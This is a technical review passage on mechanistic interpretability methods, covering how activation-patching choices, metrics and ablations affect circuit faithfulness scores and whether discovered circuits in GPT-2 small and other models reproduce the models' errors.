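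The method used to corrupt a prompt can reverse the sign of an effect. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping names with adding random noise to the tokens, which Meng and colleagues used in causal tracing. Under noise, one head in GPT-2 small that helps detect repeated names appeared to hurt performance. The three name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never encounters in normal use, and recommend swapping words where possible. A partly competent model may already be uncertain between the two names, so researchers would struggle to distinguish that uncertainty from damage caused by the noise.

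Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components without a corrupted prompt, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular contrast. They paraphrase each prompt and look for directions that the gradients of the paraphrases share. A gradient measures how the model's loss would respond to small changes in its parameters. They still have to define a loss for the task, and if they define it by the right answer, the method still assumes that the model solves the task.

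### Components that hide one another

Patching one component at a time can miss components that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C is connected to the output. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds all three components. Denoising A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of A and B (an OR gate), denoising finds all three, but noising finds only C because either input can support C without the other.

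In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type of gate, ADDER, where each input contributes separately to the total. Noising and denoising both detect its inputs, so they searched GPT-2 small in both directions and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. On IOI, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which fits the idea of backups, whereas the AND gates usually joined components with different functions. The labels are approximate because some ADDER connections get the wrong label if one search keeps many more connections than the other. The proportions of the three types also depended on the search method.

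Heuristics that add up to a threshold do not fit any one of these types. Suppose that three heuristics each add 1 to the margin when they support the right answer, and that the model otherwise prefers the wrong answer by 1.5. If all three are active on the clean prompt and none on the corrupted prompt, the margins are +1.5 and −1.5. Noising one heuristic lowers the clean margin to +0.5, and the model still answers correctly. Denoising one raises the corrupted margin to −0.5, and the model still answers wrongly. A researcher who checks only whether the answer changes will see no effect in either direction, but the normalized effect correctly attributes 33% of the difference between the clean and corrupted margins to each heuristic.

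On another clean prompt, only two of the heuristics may be active. The margin is then +0.5, and removing either heuristic reverses the answer, so the two look like inputs to an AND gate. The network is the same on both prompts, but whether a heuristic looks redundant or essential depends on the size of the margin, which is often small in a partly competent model.

The margin doesn't help if the threshold is inside the network. Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when at least two of the three heuristics are active, and only that neuron affects the output. Then changing one heuristic doesn't change the margin.

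| How the inputs combine | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed (AND) | Removes the effect | No change |
| Any one is enough (OR) | No change | Restores the effect |
| Each adds to the margin (ADDER) | Partial change | Partial change |
| An internal neuron needs two of three | No change | No change |

A researcher can find the inputs to such a neuron by patching two components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

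In practice, backup components usually replace only part of what a noised component contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, so a noising effect of 0.3 could come from a component that normally contributes 1.0.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether the effect of one head depends on another. They measured how much the margin changed when they patched head B, first with head A in its clean state and then with head A patched as well. If the two changes are equal, the heads' effects add up. They used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where A was a head that steers attention away from the repeated name and B a head that copies the remaining one. In a typical run, the two changes differed by 2.6% of B's usual effect, and the differences were also small when they repeated the test on 24 new prompts.

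This supports single-component patching on IOI, within limits. Kadu and colleagues fixed the output of B by hand, so they did not test A's main role in the circuit, which is to change what B writes. They also call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. The largest discrepancies in their initial runs were about 0.3 logits, which is small compared with GPT-2 small's average margin on IOI but enough to reverse the answer when the margin is narrow.

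The effects of patching individual layers don't always add up to the effect of patching them together. On factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the individual layers' effects. They measured this in probability, which does not rise in proportion to the logits, so the metric may account for part of the difference.

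### Margin, probability or accuracy

Zhang and Nanda (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) both recommended measuring the margin rather than probability. The choice matters more when a dataset mixes confident and uncertain answers. The table shows how a patch that adds 0.3 to the margin would change three metrics if the model could choose only between two answers.

| Margin before the patch | Change in margin | Change in probability of the right answer | Change in answer |
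|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 percentage points | None |
| −0.2 | +0.3 | +7.5 percentage points | Wrong to right |
| +4.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 percentage points | None |

An average change in probability comes mostly from prompts on which the model was undecided, and a change in accuracy comes only from prompts where the margin between the right and wrong answers is close to zero. A researcher can therefore mistake a component that acts equally on all prompts for one that specializes in difficult cases. A researcher who measures accuracy can also credit the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the margin past zero.

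The metrics also differ in whether they detect components that oppose the right answer. Using the margin, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit in IOI. Using probability, they missed one, because the right name's probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run and no patch can lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which meant −0.027 or lower, and the missed head scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head with that metric.

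This problem mainly affects denoising, because the right answer has little probability to lose in the corrupted run. In noising, replacing an opposing component's output can raise the probability unless it is already close to 1. If the model is competent, accuracy is a worse metric than probability in both directions, because it starts near 0% in a corrupted run, where it cannot fall, and near 100% in a clean run, where it cannot rise. Partial competence helps in noising, since disabling an opposing component can visibly increase the accuracy of a model that solves, for example, 65% of its clean prompts.

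Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from its distribution in the clean run. Zhang and Nanda detected both opposing heads with it. KL divergence doesn't require a right answer, so it works on prompts the model gets wrong. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a".

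The margin has weaknesses too. It rises even when a patch only lowers the "John" logit, so a researcher should look at both logits as well as their difference. It is also insensitive to any component that raises both names' logits equally, although for IOI that is usually an advantage.

### How stable are the estimates?

A component's effect also varies from prompt to prompt, even when the model is competent and no ratio is involved. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched each connection in GPT-2 small individually and recorded the raw change in the output metric. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With that much variation, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the average, which is tolerable. But it would be a mistake to treat a result from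 a handful of prompts as a fixed property of the connection.

The variation was greater for attribution patching, a fast approximation that many researchers use because exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching multiplies the planned change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and a single backward pass provides these gradients for all components. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation often exceeded the average with this method. When they repeatedly resampled the prompts and searched for a circuit with methods of this family, two circuits shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either.

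Attribution patching is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares attribution patching's estimates with the results of exact patching. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The correction adds a term for the curvature of the response, calculated in five steps.

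| Model and task | Error of attribution patching | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% |

The errors are much larger for facts than for IOI, and the correction helps less. The comparison can't establish that weaker performance on facts is the cause, because the prompts were also corrupted differently. Zhang and Wang swapped names for IOI, but for facts they replaced a word with a random token, which may be a more disruptive change.

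Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how later layers respond rather than to the patched component itself. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. To catch such cases, they compare the size of the curvature term with the original estimate and flag the component if the ratio is above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this check caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components.

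Thresholds are especially difficult for gradient-based methods. An attention head that gives a token almost no attention has a gradient close to zero, although a large enough change could make it attend to that token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that an attention weight α becomes large only once the underlying score changes by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. *EAP-GP* (2025) tries to avoid such flat regions by following a path between the two prompts where the gradient does not vanish. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient estimates miss every input to an OR gate when noising and every input to an AND gate when denoising, whereas a step-by-step search finds at least some of them. If a model relies on heuristics that reach a threshold only in combination, a researcher who uses attribution patching to choose components for further study may discard the relevant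 ones.

### What still works when margins are small

The simplest remedy is to report the undivided change in the margin, together with the clean and corrupted margins. The patches in the first table would then score +0.3, +0.3 and +0.2, which correctly shows that they all helped "Mary" by similar amounts. A change of 0.3 also has a direct meaning, since it multiplies the ratio of the two names' probabilities by 1.35. However, logits have different typical sizes in different models. To compare models, a researcher can divide by the average gap if it is clearly different from zero.

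Kulumba and colleagues report unnormalized changes too, but they average the absolute values. These averages show how sensitive the model is to each layer, but not whether restoring the layer helps or hurts.

Another remedy is to measure support for the answer the model gave. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for a model's stated confidence, which has no answer key. Its margin is the logit of the confidence level the model originally chose, minus the average logit of the nine alternatives. The paper also counts how often a patch changes the model's choice. But it normalizes some of these measurements by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap can still distort the results.

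Redefining the margin as the lead of the model's own answer doesn't change the normalized effect when there are only two answers. In the example with margins of −1.0 and −0.5, the model's own answer is "John". Its lead is 1.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 0.3 after the patch, so the score is still −40%. The negative score now makes sense, because the patch moved the model away from the answer it gave on the clean prompt. But the model chose "John" on both prompts, so the researcher can't use this pair to explain why it chose "John" over the other answer. That requires a second prompt on which the model answers differently.

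This approach would suit the failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found in GPT-2 small. A researcher could pair a sentence about "the keys" that the model completes wrongly with the same sentence about another object, which the model completes correctly. The researcher would measure the margin between the right name and the wrong answer the model actually gives. Patching in both directions could then show which components account for the model failing on one sentence and succeeding on the other.

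*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches activations between two runs of the same prompt. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one run can produce a correct answer and another a false one. The experiment inserts activations from the correct run into the false one and vice versa, with control patches to check whether any foreign activation would have the same effect. It covers only eight prompts, with three trials each. The two runs are also identical until the model happens to choose a different word, so this method can show how an error persists or how a patch might correct it, but not why the model was undecided.

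## Can a circuit score as faithful and still get individual answers wrong?

A circuit can match a model's average margin almost exactly and still give different answers on many prompts. Researchers usually calculate faithfulness from margins averaged over a dataset, so margins that are too large on some prompts can offset margins that are too small on others. The average also easily hides the model's errors, because there are usually few of them.

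### The standard score

To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and measures the margin that remains. For a baseline, the researcher ablates every component, which leaves an empty circuit. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both define faithfulness as

F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the average margin. F is 1 if the circuit has the same average margin as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit.

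Suppose a model has a margin of +4 on 90 prompts and −1 on the other 10, which it gets wrong. Its average margin is 3.5. If the empty circuit's margin is 0, F is the circuit's average margin divided by 3.5. The table compares the model with three possible circuits.

| | Margin on the 90 correct prompts | Margin on the 10 errors | Average margin | F | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +4.0 | −1.0 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
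| Circuit A | +3.9 | +0.5 | 3.56 | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |
| Circuit B | +3.8 | +0.8 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Circuit C | +2.6 | −1.0 | 2.24 | 0.64 | 10 of 10 |

Circuit A scores 1.02 but gives the right answer on all ten prompts that the model gets wrong. Circuit B does the same and scores exactly 1, because its losses of 0.2 on each of 90 prompts cancel its gains of 1.8 on each of the other 10. Circuit C gives the model's answer on all 100 prompts but scores 0.64, because it favors the right answers less strongly than the model does. Rai and colleagues describe 0.8 as the usual target, so a researcher using it would accept A and B and reject C.

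The rarer the errors, the less they affect the score. If GPT-2 small had a margin of −1 on each of its 884 errors in 100,000 IOI prompts, and a circuit had a margin of +1 on those same prompts, the average margin would rise by less than 0.02 and F by about 0.005. F therefore can't show whether a circuit reproduces these errors. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits with high scores often miss most of them.

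A circuit can match the model's margin on every prompt and still give different answers when there are more than two to choose from. In MIB, the margin compares the right answer with the answer that would be right for the corrupted prompt. Suppose these are A and D for a science question, and the model scores A 2 logits above D but answers B. A circuit that also scores A 2 logits above D but answers A has the same margin.

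An average can also hide a circuit's failure on a whole group of prompts. Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B which object was in a given box. A circuit they found from prompts about the first object scored 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. If a test set contained nine first-object prompts for every eighth-object prompt, and the model's margins on both were similar, the circuit would still score about 0.86.

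### What a score above 1 means

F is above 1 when the circuit's average margin is larger than the full model's, and below 0 when that margin is smaller than the empty circuit's. A circuit that scores 1.2 is better at the task than the model, but a worse description of the model than a circuit that scores 1.

A circuit can reach such a score by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the heads that lower the right name's logit in IOI. It can also do so by turning errors into correct answers, as Circuit A does. The omitted components may be the reason a partly competent model fails, even if they look like a minor detail in a competent one.

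Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help a model perform a task, while others want every component that affects its performance, for better or worse. MIB therefore has a separate score for each goal. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, the scores are

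CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model. Higher is better, so a method improves its score by leaving out harmful components. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Its best value is 0, and a circuit that outperforms the model scores as badly as one that falls equally far short. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the connections.

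The two goals can lead to very different circuits. Arad and colleagues report that EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that estimates the effect of each connection, has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. This CPR means that, averaged over all circuit sizes, the circuits' margins were more than three times as far above the baseline as the full model's. The CMD score must come from different circuits, because the CMD of any one set of circuits is at least the distance between its CPR and 1, which here is 2.20. Presumably the method kept the most helpful connections for CPR and the most influential ones, helpful or harmful, for CMD.

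Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour, which makes it the better choice for a partly competent model. But CMD averages over prompts before taking the absolute value, so the differences between the model and a circuit like B would cancel out and add nothing to the distance. Taking the absolute difference on each prompt would prevent this, but Circuit B would still score better than Circuit C. The average difference from the model's margin is 0.36 for B and 1.26 for C, although only C gives the model's answers.

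CMD also gives little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want to interpret. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and only about 1% comes from circuits with up to 1%. A method that recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03. Several of the best methods have that score for IOI in GPT-2 small.

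### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence avoids some of these problems because it compares all the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign. For one prompt it is

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. It is never negative, so a difference on one prompt cannot cancel a difference on another.

If the two names were the only possible tokens, Circuit A's average KL divergence would be 0.026, and more than 99% of that would come from the ten errors. KL divergence is therefore much more sensitive to the errors than F is. But Circuit C's average is almost the same, 0.025, because many small differences in confidence add up to as much as a few reversed answers. A researcher who sees only the average can't tell which of these produced it. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that circuits can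 miss errors even when the search for them tried to minimize KL divergence.

The divergence can also become infinite if a computer rounds the circuit's very small probability for a token down to zero while the model's probability for that token is above zero. Wu and colleagues had this problem with Pythia-160M and reported differences in logits or probabilities instead.

Méloux and colleagues use a more direct measure, circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. It is 10% for Circuit A and 0% for Circuit C. In their experiments, circuit error correlated closely with KL divergence, so cases like A and C may be uncommon. But circuit error is still an average over all prompts. If a model errs on 1% of prompts and the circuit differs from it only by answering those prompts correctly, the circuit error is only 1%.

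### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, which values they inserted, and whether they ablated every token position.

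Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, treating each token position separately. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's average margin, with no baseline subtracted. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median percentage rose well above 100%. Ablating with values from another prompt gave lower scores than ablating with averages. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position instead of sparing the positions the circuit uses.

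Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second, and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of ablation still matters for newer circuits. The table gives F for four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one if the output barely changes without it, and Edge Pruning trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. The learned constants are replacement values chosen to keep the output close to the full model's.

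| Circuit | Averages | Values from another prompt | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The Edge Pruning circuit has the score furthest from 1 when the ablation uses averages (1.49) and the score closest to 1 when it uses values from another prompt (1.00). This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the circuit's size using values from another prompt. Even so, each score depends on both the circuit and the ablation.

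Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. If a researcher replaces outputs with zero, an IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The researchers demonstrated this on a small Tracr network that calculates what share of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero breaks the network. Three search methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once they defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation as the search.

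A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether the test keeps all of its components' connections or only selected ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which Pythia models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected. Miller and colleagues found the opposite on IOI, where keeping only the selected connections raised the score. The extra connections probably helped the model reach the right answer in the copying task and hindered it in IOI.

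### The worst cases

Average scores are also a poor guide to a circuit's worst failures. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) deliberately searched for the worst cases in published circuits for IOI, for the Python documentation task, and for a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each task, the paper combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and calculated the KL divergence between model and circuit for all million pairs.

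| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |

A maximum of 5.6 standard deviations is not extraordinary for a million pairs, since a million independent draws from a normal distribution would produce a maximum of about 4.9. The test was also harsher than the original ones, because the two prompts in a pair could mention different places and objects. But when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the prompts as the original studies had, the worst cases became more extreme relative to the average, even though the circuits did better on average. The averages fell to 0.59 for IOI and 1.38 for Python documentation, and the worst cases were 15 and 10 standard deviations above them.

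In the worst IOI pair, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model answered "Tiffany" and the circuit answered "them". The margin between "Tiffany" and "Sean" might not reveal this failure, because "them" is neither name. Seven of the ten worst Python cases shared a corrupted prompt, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit usually predicted "file", which was not in the clean prompt.

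uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of GPT-2 small outside the IOI circuit become active when the object is romantic. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same clean sentence. The greater-than circuit failed less seriously, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

Some of the published divergences are hard to reconcile with the listed answers. In two of the worst IOI pairs, the circuit and the model have the same top answer, yet the divergence is above 13, which would normally mean that the circuit gave the model's answer almost no probability. The changed answers are therefore clearer evidence of failure than the sizes of the divergences.

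Researchers can estimate how bad the rare cases are with far fewer than a million pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a value that the divergence exceeds on at most 1% of inputs. But if a model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts, that limit could hold even if the circuit failed on every prompt the model gets wrong.

### How stable are circuit scores?

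Later work has examined how much circuits and their scores depend on the data. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the model on an average of 44% of prompts. The average was 15% when they paraphrased the prompts instead, but the two averages are not directly comparable because they did not paraphrase the verb agreement task, on which some circuits differed from the model about three-quarters of the time.

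The circuits' structure varied more than their scores. With resampled prompts, the standard deviation was about 12% of the mean for circuit error and 34% of the mean for the overlap between circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting both, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%.

Finding different circuits on different data doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits separately on common and rare tokens. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on both kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of these circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This suggests that the search had chosen among interchangeable connections. But two circuits that perform well on both kinds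 of token may still make different mistakes.

Attempts to make circuits more stable can remove evidence about errors. Arad and colleagues describe a team that resampled the training data and discarded connections whose estimated effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The team's method, which also changed how connections were selected, had some of the best CMD scores on IOI but did worse than plain EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B (0.45 versus 0.14). A connection with an inconsistent effect may be noise, or it may belong to a heuristic that helps on some prompts and causes errors on others. A researcher studying partial competence would want to find such a heuristic.

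Scores on single prompts can also be unreliable. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme ones to small denominators rather than to bad circuits. They also found that adding connections to a circuit can make its score much worse. On one sentence, the distance between F and 1 was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. The small circuit may have matched the model on that sentence by coincidence.

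Wu and colleagues therefore prefer to divide total effects over all prompts, as the standard score does, and to be more lenient about prompts on which the model's behaviour changes only slightly. This is reasonable for measuring how much of a model's overall behaviour a circuit recovers. But if the model's margin is −0.1, a circuit that differs from it by only 0.2 can give the opposite answer, and a lenient score will barely change.

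## Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

In most published tests, circuits reproduce a model's right answers much more reliably than its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues showed this in September 2026 by comparing circuits' answers with models' answers on each prompt, scoring the prompts a model got right separately from those it got wrong. They tested four kinds of circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong.

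### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues take the candidate with the highest logit as the answer, for the circuit as well as for the model, and calculate two shares:

correct agreement = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right)

error agreement = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong)

To count towards error agreement, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model. If the right answer to a science question is A and the model answers B, a circuit that answers A or C disagrees with the model.

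A circuit that always gave the right answer would have a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%. A circuit that picked a candidate at random would score 50% on both measures for IOI, which has two candidate names, and 25% for a question with four options. An error agreement of 40% is therefore poor on IOI and fairly good on a four-option question.

The model makes few errors on IOI, so a single score for all prompts would mostly reflect the prompts it gets right. The 26-head circuit would score 98.8%, although its error agreement is only 15.2%.

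### The docstring task

The model makes few errors on IOI. Zhang and colleagues also used the Python documentation task, on which the model fails more than a third of the time. The task uses docstrings, which explain what a Python function does and are written inside it. In the format used here, each argument has its own line, which begins with ":param".

One of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's prompts defines a function with the arguments "order, match, fields, model, old, parent". The docstring describes "fields" and "model", and the model has to predict the next name, "old". To do this, it has to find "model" in the definition and name the argument after it. It can't succeed by counting lines, because the docstring skips the first two arguments.

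The model is a four-layer transformer with 32 attention heads and no MLPs. Researchers published a circuit of eight heads for it in 2023. Within the definition, some of these heads carry information about each argument to the next argument's position. Another head carries the name of the last documented argument to the end of the prompt. Two heads in the last layer then attend to the argument whose predecessor matches that name and copy it to the output.

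The original study judged the circuit by how often it chose the right name. With three more heads added, the circuit did so on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. Miller and colleagues discuss these figures as a measure of faithfulness, but a circuit and a model with these accuracies could give the same answer on anywhere from 14% to 98% of prompts.

Earlier evidence suggested that the circuit would have trouble reproducing the model's errors. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%. Those heads evidently contribute to many of the model's mistakes, and neither is in the circuit.

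### Results on IOI

For IOI, Zhang and colleagues compared Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads with circuits from three automated methods: ACDC (402 connections), EAP-IG (6,498) and Edge Pruning (about 260). All three methods were set up to minimize the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, and none rewarded right answers as such, so a perfect search would have found a circuit that also reproduced the model's errors.

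The table gives correct agreement followed by error agreement, in percent, for each way of replacing what lies outside the circuit.

| Circuit | Averages | Values from another prompt | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| ACDC | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
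| Edge Pruning | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

The 26-head circuit recovers almost all of the model's average margin when averages replace the other heads (F = 0.956). But its error agreement is only 15.2%. Because there are only two names to choose from, it gives the right name on the other 84.8% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. On the full set of 100,000 prompts, it would share about 134 of the model's 884 errors and make roughly 500 of its own, so its accuracy would be slightly higher than the model's.

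A higher error agreement isn't always an improvement. With values from another prompt, the 26-head circuit reproduces 40.6% of the errors, but it also chooses the wrong name on 8.8% of the prompts the model gets right, up from 0.5%. On a task with two candidates, anything that makes a circuit choose the repeated name more often will raise its error agreement. EAP-IG has the best error agreement in every column without losing much correct agreement. Its circuit has about 16 times as many connections as ACDC's, which may explain some of the difference.

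Searches that aimed to match the model's own output still lost its errors. One likely reason is that the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find circuits. A connection that matters only for those prompts has little effect on the average divergence, so a search for a small circuit will usually drop it.

Looking for the largest divergences does not solve this problem. In the worst IOI cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model is right and the circuit is usually wrong. When they paired the prompts as the original studies had, the circuit typically failed by repeating the subject's name or giving a name from the other prompt, with great confidence. The model's errors may rarely appear in such a list because the model tends to be less confident when it errs, and a very large divergence is more likely when the model is sure of its answer.

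### Tasks with many errors

The results are less uniform on the docstring task. The table shows them with averages replacing everything outside the circuit. The last column combines both kinds of prompt, using the model's accuracy of 64.6%.

| Circuit | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Agreement on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight published heads | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
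| ACDC, 52 connections | 0.99 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| ACDC, 129 connections | 0.73 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the model's errors slightly better than its right answers. Choosing at random among the 14 candidates would match only about 7% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit also gives the model's answer most often overall, yet it has the lowest F. A researcher who chose among these circuits by F would take one of the two that reproduce the fewest errors.

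That reversal does not occur with every kind of ablation. When the ablation uses learned constants, the EAP-IG circuit is the best of the four by most standards. It has an F of 1.04, a correct agreement of 89.9% and an error agreement of 60.0%.

A small gap between the two kinds of agreement can also be a bad sign, because the gap shrinks when correct agreement falls. For the eight published heads, replacing the averages with values from another prompt reduces the gap from 41 percentage points to 8. Error agreement hardly changes (38.9%), but correct agreement drops to 47.2%.

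The model got about a third of the prompts used to find the docstring circuits wrong, which may have helped EAP-IG. But a high share of errors is not enough on its own, because errors were even more common in Gemma-2 2B's data for the harder ARC science questions, and its small circuit still reproduced right answers much better than wrong ones. This gap is hard to see in the usual benchmark scores for this model and task. The CPR is 1.00 and the CMD is 0.05, both close to the values for a perfect match, although these scores mostly reflect much larger circuits.

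### Are the errors only close calls?

A sceptic could say that errors are not special. If the model errs mainly when its margin is small, any disturbance will reverse many of its errors, and it would reverse correct answers with equally small margins just as often.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. Here the margin is the lead of the model's top candidate over its second, so it is positive for errors too. They found partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors and all but two of the 3,536 docstring errors. The table shows how many percentage points higher correct agreement was than error agreement, before and after matching.

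| Task and circuit | Replacement | Gap, all prompts | Gap, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads | Averages | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Averages | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Another prompt | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Docstring, eight heads | Averages | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Averages | −3.8 | −12.6 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | Another prompt | 25.1 | −8.2 |

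The sceptic appears to be right about Llama on the science questions. The circuit reproduces 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the narrow ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. Matching also shrank several other gaps on ARC, but Gemma-2 2B kept gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easier questions at three circuit sizes.

On IOI, narrow margins explain much less of the gap between how often circuits reproduce the model's right answers and how often they reproduce its errors. All twelve combinations of circuit and ablation still had a gap after matching right answers and errors by margin. The 26-head circuit reproduced 94.9% of narrow right answers and 14.8% of equally narrow errors.

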